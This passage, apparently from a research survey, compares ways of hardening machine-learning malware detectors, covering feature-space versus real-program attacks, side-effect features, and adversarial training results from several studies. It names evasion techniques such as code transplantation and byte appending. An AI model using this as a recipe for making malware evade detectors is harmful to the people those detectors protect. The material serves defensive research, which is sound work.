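On SOREL-20M, the two detectors differ by less than one percentage point up to a budget of 0.05. At 0.1 the Bayesian detector is 15 points better, but it already misses more than a third of the malware, and at 0.3 it misses more than three quarters. On EMBER the advantage appears at smaller budgets and reaches 14 points. Both detectors use a threshold of 0.5, which does not guarantee equal false positive rates, so some of the Bayesian detector's advantage may come from flagging more files. Doan and colleagues did compare detectors at equal false positive rates on unaltered SOREL-20M files. There, Bayesian networks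 detected up to 20% more malware than single networks when few false alarms were allowed, which is useful because antivirus products have to operate in this range.

Another experiment gives different figures for PGD on a Bayesian hardened detector, 70.0% at a budget of 0.1 and 30.8% at 0.3. Doan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which is about half as large as the advantage over a single network at 0.1. The same experiment reports 92.2% under one-step FGSM at a budget of 0.3, which they take as a sign that robustness carries over to other attacks. But FGSM is much weaker than PGD, so a detector trained against PGD should resist it too.

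#### Two sets of real altered malware

The most striking results come from working malware. Doan and colleagues made Set A by adding a section of 100,000 identical bytes to each of 7,137 viruses from an earlier study. Set B is 1,001 altered files released by Erdemir and colleagues, who made them with the greedy attack from their own tests. The figures are the percentage of files each detector caught. LightGBM is a detector built from decision trees.

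| Detector | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 92.5 | 11.2 |
| One ordinary network | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| Bayesian, not hardened | 72.5 | 83.1 |
| One hardened network | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Bayesian, hardened | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The 99.9% measures the hardened Bayesian detector's resistance to a fixed alteration and to examples transferred from another model, not to a direct attack. The padding in Set A is the same for every file and every detector. Set B predates the detector, and LightGBM's collapse on Set B suggests that the greedy attack had targeted a model of that kind.

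The figure is also higher than the detector's results on unaltered malware, which were 95.5% on SOREL-20M and 89.2% on EMBER. Either these files are easier to recognize than average, or the added bytes make a hardened network more likely to flag them. To tell which, it would help to know the detection rate for the same files before alteration and how often the detector flags benign files with similar padding.

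Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement over an ordinary network on both sets. It raised a single network's detection rate by 23 points on Set A and 17 on Set B, and the Bayesian version added another 7 to 8 points. Without adversarial training, using several networks instead of one raised the rate by only 3 points on Set A and 8 on Set B.

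## Why an altered feature vector may match no working program

Doan and colleagues trained only on altered vectors, but they argue that a detector resistant to altered vectors also resists altered programs. Their argument depends on how programs and vectors correspond.

### From programs to vectors and back

Researchers call the set of actual programs the problem space. Feature extraction φ gives each program exactly one vector, but many programs can share a vector because it leaves out most of what a program contains. In the API-call checklist of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, two files that make the same calls in a different order have the same 22,761 zeros and ones.

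Some altered vectors match no program at all. For example, the shares in EMBER's byte-entropy histogram always sum to 1. If a training attack raises ten of these shares by 0.03 each and lowers none, they sum to 1.3, which is impossible for any file.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that the feature mapping φ is neither injective nor surjective. For software, it isn't differentiable either. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient back to the pixels, because a small change in a pixel causes a small change in what the network computes from it. An edit to a program, by contrast, either flips a binary feature or leaves it unchanged. An attacker can therefore use the gradient of the loss to find which feature to change, but not which edit would change it.

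Finding a program that matches an altered vector is called the inverse mapping problem. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, still describes φ, the mapping from programs to feature vectors, as impossible to invert or differentiate. According to Li and colleagues, researchers design many attacks on the assumption that φ can be inverted, and make this workable by ignoring dependencies between features. A program built from the altered vector may then produce a different vector when its features are extracted again.

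An adversarial example is *realizable* only if it corresponds to a working program that still does what the original malware did. Even a vector that belongs to a program may be useless to an attacker, because that program might be harmless, such as a calculator.

### Four conditions for a realistic altered program

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic altered program, and each limits the vectors that an attacker can reach.

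An attacker can make only certain changes, called the available transformations. The add-only rule is an attempt to express one limit on these changes in terms of features.

The altered program must also preserve the original's behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the definition treats them as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a chosen set. This condition rules out changes to the features that the malicious behaviour requires. If the tests are too weak, broken programs pass them, and more vectors appear reachable than are.

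Plausibility means that the program would look genuine to a person who inspected it, which is hard to check automatically.

Finally, the program must survive preprocessing, the clean-up a defender may run before extracting features. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize the manifest additions of Grosse and colleagues because a defender can delete unused permissions.

Some of these constraints can't be written as rules about feature vectors. For example, an attacker may need to keep a program about as large as typical benign ones, but that limit can't be expressed if the features don't include size. Plausibility and preprocessing also depend on who inspects the program and how, so the vectors an attacker can reach can differ between defenders.

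### Side-effect features

A change to a program often alters more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra ones side-effect features and collect them in a vector η:

$$\phi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

Here z is the original program, x is its feature vector, T(z) is the altered program, and δ* is the change found by an attack in feature space. Suppose δ* adds one API call. The call needs valid parameters, and the program may have to import other code to make it. Both can switch on further features. These features follow no particular direction of the gradient, so they may lower the malware score further or raise it again. Adding the same call can also have different side effects in different programs.

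Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection. PGD also moves a vector back into a permitted region after each step, but a simple formula is enough when that region is a ball or an add-only set. The region of realistic programs has no such formula and may consist of separate pieces, so one generally cannot calculate η in advance.

How the side effects change evasion depends on how far the attack lowered the malware score. If δ* gives the lowest score that the feature-space rules allow, a real program whose vector satisfies those rules cannot score lower. If δ* only just crosses the decision boundary, the side effects may push the program back to the malicious side or further into the benign side.

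Side effects also depend on the representation. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks from different fields. The four attacks on images, audio and text had no side effects, nor did one that appends bytes to Windows files to fool a network that reads raw bytes. Both attacks that insert existing code into Android apps had side effects.

### The argument for training in feature space anyway

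Doan and colleagues treat the restrictions on real programs as an advantage for the defender. Every realistic altered program has a vector, even if many vectors have no program. Suppose the perturbation set S(x) contains the vectors of all realistic versions of a malware file z:

$$\{\phi(z') : z' \text{ is a realistic version of } z\} \subseteq S(x)$$

If the detector flags every vector in S(x), it also flags every realistic version of the file, so the defender never has to solve the inverse mapping problem or check that a program runs.

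The argument builds on a theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues that if a realistic program evades the detector, some permitted feature vector does too. They prove it by contradiction, assuming that such a program exists but that no permitted vector evades the detector. The conditions on programs are at least as strict as the rules for vectors, so the program's vector is permitted. That vector also evades the detector, which contradicts the assumption.

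A permitted feature vector may evade the detector without matching any program. Pierazzi and colleagues show that an evading vector guarantees an evading program if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value without changing the others. Attackers can do this with the pixels of an image, but seldom with the features of a program. *Phantomware* (2026) describes malware for which no working variant evades a given detector.

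The possibility that an altered vector matches no working program is also a practical reason to train on vectors. A defender who trains on real altered programs may get few or no examples from each file, whereas a search in feature space can alter every malware vector in the dataset. Doan and colleagues add that nobody had a method for adversarial training on real programs at the scale of SOREL-20M, which has nearly 20 million files.

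### Testing the premises

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is guaranteed only if its premises are true. One premise is that the permitted set contains every vector an attacker can reach. Pierazzi and colleagues build this into their definitions by deriving the rules for vectors from the conditions on programs. Li and colleagues similarly define the attacker's feature changes as all the differences φ(z′) − φ(z) that changes to programs can produce. A set defined in this way includes every reachable vector. But they also note that listing every possible change to a program is often infeasible, so researchers work with an estimate. Training attacks use chosen sets, such as the add-only set or a ball, which may leave out reachable vectors.

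An invented detector with four binary features shows how this can happen:

- a: the program calls a function that malware often uses;
- b: the program calls a printing function, which is typical of benign software;
- c: the program contains version information, also typical of benign software;
- d: the program imports fewer than ten functions, which is typical of small malware.

The detector computes the score 2a − 0.5b − 0.5c + 2d − 2 and flags a program if the result is above 0. A malware file imports nine functions and has the vector [1,0,0,1]. Its attacker can only add the printing call or version information. The printing call requires a tenth import, so switching b on also switches d off. In the notation above, δ* is [0,1,0,0] and η is [0,0,0,−1].

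| Vector [a,b,c,d] | In the add-only set | Matches a version of this malware | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0,1] | yes | yes, the original | 2.0 |
| [1,0,1,1] | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| [1,1,0,1] | yes | no | 1.5 |
| [1,1,1,1] | yes | no | 1.0 |
| [1,1,0,0] | no | yes | −0.5 |
| [1,1,1,0] | no | yes | −1.0 |

The detector flags all four permitted vectors, so its robust accuracy on this file is 100%. The attacker still evades it with a single addition, because a side effect of that addition moves the program's vector outside the add-only set, even though the attacker removed nothing from the program.

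More training on the same set would not fix this, because the training attack never produces a version of this malware with d switched off. Each training step on [1,1,1,1] also raises the weight of d along with the others, so the detector may come to rely more on a feature that the attacker can switch off. The defender could instead allow the training attack to switch d off whenever it switches b on, but the defender would need to know about the dependency. With thousands of features, many such dependencies may go unnoticed.

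The argument also requires the detector to resist every vector in the permitted set. Doan and colleagues state their result for all vectors that satisfy the feature-space constraints, but their training attack changes each feature by no more than a fixed budget, and their detection rates fell steeply as the budget grew. A defender can limit the permitted set to vectors within a small budget, but real alterations may then fall outside it. A larger set is more likely to contain them but is harder to resist in full.

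Complete resistance to a large set can also be undesirable. Without a budget, the add-only set of a malware vector contains the vector of every benign program that has all the malware's features plus others. A detector that flags the whole set also flags those benign programs.

Nor does training prove that the detector resists the set. The objective lowers an average loss, while the argument needs a correct answer for every permitted version of a file. Li and colleagues found no theoretical evidence that a defence that works on the training set also works on other adversarial examples. A test can't fill this gap either, as a comparison of three evasion rates shows. If the permitted set contains all reachable vectors, then

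$$\text{rate for realistic programs} \;\le\; \text{true rate for permitted vectors} \;\ge\; \text{measured rate for permitted vectors}$$

The true evasion rate is the share of malware with at least one permitted vector that evades the detector. Attackers using real programs cannot exceed this rate, but nobody knows what it is. The measured rate can be far too low, as Verwer and colleagues showed with a better search, so it is not an upper limit for real programs. A certificate would provide one, but only for the set of vectors it covers.

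By this argument, training on vectors could be enough under ideal conditions. Experiments with real altered malware are needed to measure how well it protects an actual detector.

### When malware and benign software have the same vector

A detector can't distinguish altered malware from a benign program with the same feature vector, even if the permitted set is ideal and the search is perfect. Suppose the defender in the four-feature example discovers the side effect and adds [1,1,0,0] to the permitted set. This vector then appears in training with the label "malicious". If the training data also include a benign program that calls the same suspicious function, prints, contains no version information and imports thirty functions, the same vector also appears with the label "benign".

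The detector's only input is the vector, so it gives both programs the same malware probability p. Their combined loss is

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

The combined loss on the two programs is lowest at p = 0.5, where each has a loss of 0.69. At any threshold, the detector flags both programs or neither. Giving altered malware more weight in the loss raises p, but this only determines which of the two programs the detector gets wrong. Every network in the Bayesian detector receives the same vector for both programs, so their average output is also the same. *PAD* can abstain, but it would have to abstain on both.

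In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues called this case mimicry evasion. They distinguished it from blind-spot evasion, in which altered malware falls in a region of feature space with few or no training examples. Retraining can correct a blind spot because the region contains no benign programs that the detector would then misclassify.

The paper divides the increase in error caused by an attack into two parts. Let $f^*$ be the best possible classifier for the original data and $f'$ the best possible one for the altered data. Let $E$ and $E_a$ be a classifier's error rates before and after the attack. The feature vulnerability, $E_a(f') - E(f^*)$, is the increase that would remain even after ideal retraining. The learning vulnerability is the rest, $E_a(f^*) - E_a(f')$. In a hypothetical example, $f^*$ has an error rate of 2% before the attack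 and 40% after it, while $f'$ has a rate of 15% on the altered data. Ideal retraining would remove 25 of the 38 percentage points of increase, and the other 13 are the feature vulnerability, which no training method can remove.

#### The experiment on Flash files

Maiorca and colleagues studied malicious files for Flash, a format then common for animations and games on web pages. Their dataset had 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files. They described each file by 50 features, which were counts of structural elements and API calls, each capped at 10. The attack altered the feature vectors and could only increase the counts. They also built a few working altered files by hand to show that it was possible.

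The researchers made three altered versions of each of 1,000 malicious vectors, with 50, 100 and 150 changes, and added all 3,000 to the training data. This single round of adversarial retraining brought little improvement. At a false positive rate of 5%, detectors that used support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, caught none of the attacks with 100 changes. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, still caught 40%. But the attack on the random forests used examples made against a different model, so they may not be more robust.

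To find out whether the features were to blame, Maiorca and colleagues measured how far the distributions of benign vectors, p_b, and malicious vectors, p_m, overlap:

$$BC = \int \sqrt{p_b(x)\,p_m(x)}\,dx$$

This quantity, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 0 if the distributions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. Half of it is an upper bound on the error of the best possible classifier. The table shows how much the attack raised this bound, where 0 means no change and 0.5 is the largest possible increase.

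| Detector under attack | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Retrained | 0.081 | 0.131 |

The overlap grew with the number of changes, and it grew more when the attack targeted the retrained detector, probably because retraining had closed some blind spots and the attack had to move the malware closer to benign files. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that retraining cannot remove the vulnerability of these features, because none of them is much more common in malware than in benign files.

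The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. They rely on the assumption that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and a higher upper bound doesn't mean that the unavoidable error rose by the same amount. An increase of 0.131 is also far from complete overlap, so the experiment shows that malware moved towards benign software, but not that it became indistinguishable from it. Maiorca and colleagues also report that retraining barely affected performance on unaltered files, which they attribute to the altered malware still being considerably different from benign files. If so, adversarial training with fresh examples might have achieved more than their single round of retraining. The limit doesn't depend on this experiment, since no classifier can separate identical vectors.

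#### Why only new features can help

Two different programs can have the same vector because feature extraction has discarded whatever distinguishes them. A new feature can restore some of that information. If a fifth feature is present in the altered malware but not in the benign program, their vectors become [1,1,0,0,1] and [1,1,0,0,0], and a detector can learn to separate them. This works only until the attacker finds a way to remove the fifth feature too. Maiorca and colleagues therefore call for features that are characteristic of malicious behaviour.

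*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) also argues that defenders should address adversarial examples in the feature mapping, because general-purpose classifiers cannot exploit the structure of programs. Its baseline uses 40 features designed with adversarial examples in mind, compared with the thousands in EMBER. A small set gives an attacker less to manipulate, but it can also discard more information, so more programs share the same vector.

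## Whether training on altered vectors protects against real altered malware

Erdemir et al. and Doan et al. trained detectors on altered vectors, then tested them on working altered files. The hardened detectors caught more of these files than ordinary ones. Neither group trained a detector on working altered files for comparison, so their results don't show how much protection a defender loses by training on vectors instead. To measure that, researchers have to train two versions of the same detector, one on altered vectors and one on working altered files, and attack both with working altered files. Such comparisons are rare, mainly because these files take so long to produce.

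### What a working example costs

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed attacks on Windows malware detectors, botnet traffic detectors (which look for the network traffic of hijacked computers), and text classifiers. They call an attack realistic if its results could exist outside the feature space.

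| Task | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | PGD | no | 0.002 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | no | 36 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | yes | 45.3 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | no | 0.12 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | yes | 0.95 |
| Text | DeepWordBug (misspells words) | no | 0.15 |
| Text | TextFooler (substitutes synonyms) | yes | 0.7 |

The gap in speed is by far the largest for malware. PGD only does arithmetic on a vector, while AIMED alters the file itself and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that it still works. PGD would take 3 seconds to produce 1,500 examples, and AIMED would take about 19 hours.

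Attacks in feature space aren't always fast, though. MoEvA2 searches for vectors that obey known rules, such as that the number of API imports marked as present can't exceed the file's total number of imports. It takes almost as long as AIMED and still doesn't produce a program.

Pierazzi and colleagues altered most Android apps in less than 100 seconds each, and no app took more than 2,000 seconds. At 100 seconds each, altering all of the about 11,600 malicious apps in their training data once would take around 13 days of computing, and adversarial training needs new versions whenever the model changes. An attacker has a much easier task, since one evasive app may be enough.

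An attack that alters real programs also takes more work to write. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that devising changes that preserve a program's behaviour takes a lot of experimentation, whereas PGD is available in standard software libraries.

### The same Windows detector hardened both ways

For the malware comparison, Dyrmishi and colleagues used 8,792 malicious and 8,792 benign Windows files. Half of the benign files were packed, so the detector couldn't simply treat packing as a sign of malware. Each file became a vector of 24,222 static features, including header fields, imported functions and byte frequencies. The detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees.

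For adversarial retraining, they altered 1,500 malicious files with each attack, added the results to the training data as a single batch and trained again. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so they made the PGD examples against a separate neural network that performed about as well. They ran MoEvA2 with and without the rules about features. All of the vectors made with the rules satisfied them, compared with 2% of those made without the rules and none of those from PGD.

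The test attack, AIMED, started from malware that the detector under test had caught before alteration. For the ordinary detector, this was 1,069 files.

| Examples used in retraining | Accuracy on unaltered files (%) | Robust accuracy against AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

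Training with PGD improved the result by about six files, and training with either version of MoEvA2 made the detector slightly worse. Making the examples obey the rules didn't help either, and each example took far more computation to produce. Retraining on AIMED's working files removed about four fifths of the evasions and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered files.

Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of altered vectors from 1,500 to 6,000, and robust accuracy stayed flat. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, they never will, however much computing the defender uses. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a fourfold increase, which raised PGD's running time from 3 seconds to 12. But 6,000 is nearly the number of malicious files in the training set, so making many more vectors would have meant altering the same files repeatedly.

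The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation, because AIMED generated both the training and the test examples. The detector may have done well because its training examples were working programs, or because they came from the same attack used to test it. Testing with a second realistic attack would have helped to separate these explanations. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran such a test for text, where training on TextFooler also protected against another synonym attack, but they did not run one for malware.

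### Direction and size of the changes

To explain the failure on malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moves a vector. They measured direction by cosine similarity. If a cheap attack changes a malware vector by δ₁ and the realistic attack changes the same vector by δ₂, their similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when both changes point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For instance, [1,1,0] and [1,0,0] have a similarity of 0.71. The length of the changes doesn't matter.

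They measured size by what they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here D is Euclidean distance, x is the original malware vector, x̂ is the altered one, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest benign file that the detector classifies correctly. If that file lies at a distance of 5 and the attack moves the malware by 1, the aggressiveness is 0.2. Dividing by the distance to that file is meant to make the measure comparable across datasets whose features have different scales.

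The next table lists these measures alongside the results for malware, three botnet datasets and two text datasets. "Cheap" means PGD for malware and botnets, and DeepWordBug for text. The realistic attacks are AIMED for malware, FENCE for botnets and TextFooler for text. The last three columns give the percentage robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Ordinary | Trained on cheap | Trained on realistic |
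|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |

Malware stands out on both measures. PGD moved the malware vectors by only 2% of the distance to the nearest benign file, while AIMED moved them by 42 times that distance on average. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore argue that altered vectors help harden a detector only if they resemble the realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change.

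The other rows fit this explanation less well. For text, the changes match in direction and size about as closely as in any domain, yet unrealistic examples brought only a quarter to a third of the improvement that realistic ones did. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet training on PGD gave complete protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues offer a further reason for the text result, which is that DeepWordBug's examples cluster in a few places while TextFooler's spread along the decision boundary. For botnets, they found that both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. These explanations are plausible, but each domain needs a different one, and three domains are too few to tell which matters most.

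AIMED's average of 42 may also misrepresent a typical file. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. The two deviations have probably been swapped, in which case a few files with enormous changes pull up AIMED's average.

The list of changed features is more informative. PGD slightly changed nearly all 24,222 features, while both versions of MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies. AIMED changed 266 features in every example and 350 in more than half, mostly API imports and byte frequencies. It never changed the imported-library features because none of its edits import a library. A defender could restrict PGD to the features AIMED changes, much as Erdemir and colleagues did with their expert's mask. For future work, Dyrmishi and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which an attack that takes little compute learns the direction and size of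 its changes from a set of realistic examples.

#### How strong the botnet result is

The botnet result is the study's best evidence that training on unrealistic vectors can be enough to protect a detector. None of the PGD vectors satisfied the rules of network traffic, such as how the number of bytes depends on the number of packets, yet the detectors trained on them withstood every FENCE example.

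But FENCE is also an attack on feature vectors, and the test did not include any altered traffic. FENCE respects the known dependencies between features, so one can in principle turn its results back into traffic. Clean performance is also hard to judge. Dyrmishi and colleagues report it as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks malicious inputs above benign ones and is 0.5 for guessing. This area does not depend on the threshold, so a detector that had only become more likely to flag traffic could keep the same area and still reach a robust accuracy of 100%. On the Rbot data the ordinary detector scored only 0.64, so there was little performance to lose.

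The hardening methods also differed. The botnet detectors were neural networks, and each was trained for ten passes with PGD generating examples against it throughout. The malware detector was a random forest trained with a single batch of examples made against another model. The difference in results between botnets and malware may therefore reflect the hardening method as well as the domain.

### Android: counting features overstates robustness

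Sec-SVM is a different kind of feature-space defence for Android malware detection. It hardens DREBIN's linear classifier without adversarial examples by spreading the weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both classifiers by transplanting code from benign apps into malware, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018.

The attack evaded both classifiers with every app that the transplantation tool could process without crashing. Evading Sec-SVM took more added features, as its designers intended, but the resulting apps differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded the ordinary classifier, because one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it. The need for extra features therefore made the attack almost no harder. Sec-SVM also caught less of the unaltered test malware, 69% compared with 90% for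 the ordinary classifier.

Sec-SVM was never trained on altered vectors, so this doesn't settle whether adversarial training would have held up better. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) add an evaluation of adversarial training in several scenarios to the extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They use about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, and still conclude that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat because the attack automatically produces thousands of altered apps, in a few minutes each.

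### Training on working Windows files at scale

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, made adversarial training on working programs practical for a large neural network. Their main detector, MalConv, reads a file's raw bytes without a separate feature-extraction step. Every altered input is therefore itself a file, though most arbitrary byte changes produce one that doesn't run.

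The altered files came from three existing attacks that preserve a program's behaviour. IPR swaps instructions for equivalent ones, Disp moves code to another place in the file, and Kreuk appends bytes at the end. An IPR attack originally took 4,424 seconds on average, so making the 220,000 altered files needed for one pass over the training data would have taken 31 years.

Most of the time saved came from training on weaker examples. Lucas and colleagues limited the IPR and Disp attacks used in training to between 1 and 10 rounds, where an attacker might use 200, because the first few rounds have most of the effect. They also removed inefficiencies from the code, which cut a five-round IPR attack from 2,116 seconds to 132, and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on thirteen servers. A pass over the training data then took between one and ten days.

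The dataset held 278,316 Windows files, about half of them malicious. Of these, 126,009 were suitable for alteration because they were unpacked, they could be disassembled, and MalConv classified them correctly with high confidence. Lucas and colleagues tested each hardened model by attacking it directly, with full knowledge of the model and up to 200 rounds. They used 100 malicious files that were not used in training and repeated the attacks five times.

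They also reset each model's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of benign files, which makes the models' evasion rates comparable. The table gives evasion rates in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the share of unaltered malware that the model in the "same attack" column still caught. The ordinary model caught 96.1% of the same malware.

| Test attack | Ordinary model | Trained on random changes of the same type | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all three attacks | Unaltered malware caught |
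|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90 | 78 | 9 | 14 | 94.6 |
| IPR | 26 | 26 | 7 | 13 | 95.2 |
| Kreuk | 84 | 79 | 30 | 21 | 90.1 |

Training on weak versions of an attack protected well against the full version. Training with a single round of Disp reduced the evasion rate of the 200-round test attack from 90% to 30%. The defender therefore does not need to run as many rounds as the attacker on every training example.

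The column for random changes shows that training on realistic files gives little protection by itself. For Disp and IPR, these files had undergone the same kinds of behaviour-preserving edits as in the attacks, but the edits were random and not chosen to lower the malware score. As with images, where training on random noise also gives little protection, the protection comes from searching for changes that fool the model.

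Protection was also fairly specific to the attack used in training. Models trained on Disp still missed 65% of Kreuk's files on average, and training on IPR lowered Disp's evasion rate only to 76% in the better reported case. Training on all three attacks gave good protection against each, but the resulting model missed 8.8% of unaltered malware instead of 3.9%. Against a separate set of file edits, such as renaming and adding sections, this model had a robust accuracy of 49%, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. Some of those edits occasionally break the file.

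#### Examples that don't run

Lucas and colleagues also trained a model on files that no longer work. Their Greedy method picks the 1% of bytes that most influence the classification and sets each to the value that lowers the malware score most. This is close to feature-space training, because the search treats the bytes only as inputs to the network and ignores what they do in the program.

Training on Greedy reduced the success of all three real attacks, by 26% for Disp, 16% for IPR and 36% for Kreuk. Training on Disp or Kreuk itself protected much better against that attack, but a defender seldom knows which attack will come. Training on working Disp files reduced Kreuk's success by about 23% on average, and training on IPR files reduced Disp's success by about 16% in the case mentioned above. Both reductions were smaller than Greedy's.

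At the fixed false positive rate, the method reduced the share of unaltered malware the model caught from 96% to 86%, so the model missed more than three times as much of it as before. Lucas and colleagues suggest that broken files distort training most because they differ most from the normal data, and advise against preferring the method.

When Greedy could alter more of the bytes, 3% or 5%, performance on unaltered files fell much further and the attacks succeeded *more* often. The same happened with Kreuk, whose examples are working programs. After training that included its larger versions, the model caught only 17% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A model that separates the classes so badly needs a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, and altered malware then easily scores below it. The drop in performance on unaltered files therefore depends on how much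 the training attack changes the malware as well as on whether the examples are broken, and working files can do as much harm as broken ones.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues return to Greedy training in a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, because of its speed. They describe it as promising but far less effective in the earlier work.

### A commercial antivirus model that reads behaviour reports

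Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, decided against feature-space training from the start. They hardened a model used in a widely known commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did when it ran in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the API calls it made. They produced such reports from Windows programs dating from 2012 to 2020.

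They considered PGD unsuitable for these reports for several reasons. Changes that follow the gradient often describe behaviour that no program could show, which is the inverse mapping problem. Reports also vary in length from about ten words or symbols to hundreds of thousands, and an attacker can in theory add to them without limit, so a small budget around the original report has little meaning.

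They also argue that training on too many kinds of alteration can do harm, because adversarial training makes a model robust to particular alterations and can make it more vulnerable to others. They conclude that defenders should train on all the changes attackers can make, and possibly only on those. This conflicts with Doan and colleagues' argument for accepting impossible vectors, which assumes a model that resists the whole perturbation set. A real model has limited capacity, and resisting impossible alterations may use some of it up.

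Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which sequences of actions succeed. Each action is a change to the report, taken from a fixed list of changes that an attacker could produce by modifying the compiled program without losing its function. The algorithm applies these changes one after another until the model labels the report benign. Since it uses only changes from the list, every evasive report it produces is valid. The researchers then retrain the model on the evasive reports and repeat the procedure.

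The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at first and almost never after a few rounds of retraining. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also argue that their approach can guarantee protection against a well-defined set of changes. The choice of that set is critical because neither the training nor the guarantee covers an attacker who finds a change outside it.

### Where the results conflict

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on altered vectors improved protection against real altered Windows malware by less than one percentage point. Hardening a single network with PGD improved results on real altered files by up to 17 points for Erdemir and colleagues and 23 points for Doan and colleagues. Greedy training produced gains between these results. On Android, Bostani's detectors did substantially better against transplanted code when the training vectors followed learned rules than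 when only a budget limited them. MoEvA2's rules brought no such benefit. The studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results vary, but some explanations are more likely than others.

The number of training rounds may explain the difference in results. Grosse et al. and Maiorca et al. also got weak results from a single round of retraining, while Erdemir et al., Doan et al. and Lucas et al. generated new examples as the model changed. But retraining on one batch of AIMED files worked very well, so a single round can be enough if the examples are good.

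A more convincing explanation is that the training attacks targeted different models. AIMED searched for files that evaded a random forest, while PGD searched for vectors that evaded a neural network. Many of those vectors may not have fooled the random forest, and training a detector on examples it already classifies confidently and correctly changes it very little. This could also explain why the altered vectors neither helped nor hurt. Greedy and Kreuk training changed clean performance considerably, while PGD retraining left the accuracy of Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector unchanged at 90.60%. The explanation doesn't fully account for MoEvA2, which needs no gradients and could have attacked the random forest directly.

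The small size of the changes probably contributed too, but it can't be the full explanation, because Erdemir and colleagues gained almost ten points with changes averaging only 0.1 in length. Their test attacks affected only three groups of features, and uniform training covered all three. AIMED also changed the features for API imports, which MoEvA2 did not change.

The tests also differed in difficulty. AIMED uses a detector's verdicts to guide its search, whereas Erdemir and colleagues and Doan and colleagues used fixed sets of files, which may exaggerate the protection. But Lucas and colleagues attacked their Greedy-trained model directly and still found some protection, so easy tests alone don't explain the benefit of unrealistic examples.

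The losses in performance on unaltered files are harder to reconcile because the studies measured them differently. Lucas and colleagues found that the detection rate fell by ten points at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Erdemir and colleagues reported only overall accuracy on EMBER, which can barely change even when detection at a 0.1% false positive rate falls sharply.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' setup would allow a more decisive test, using a feature-space attack that targets the random forest and changes the same features as AIMED by similar amounts. The resulting vectors would differ from AIMED's mainly in not belonging to working programs. If retraining on them still failed, their lack of realism would be the likely reason. If it succeeded, the original failure would have come from the choice of training attack, and defenders could avoid most of the 19 hours that AIMED needs.

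## How budget, share of adversarial examples, model and features change the result

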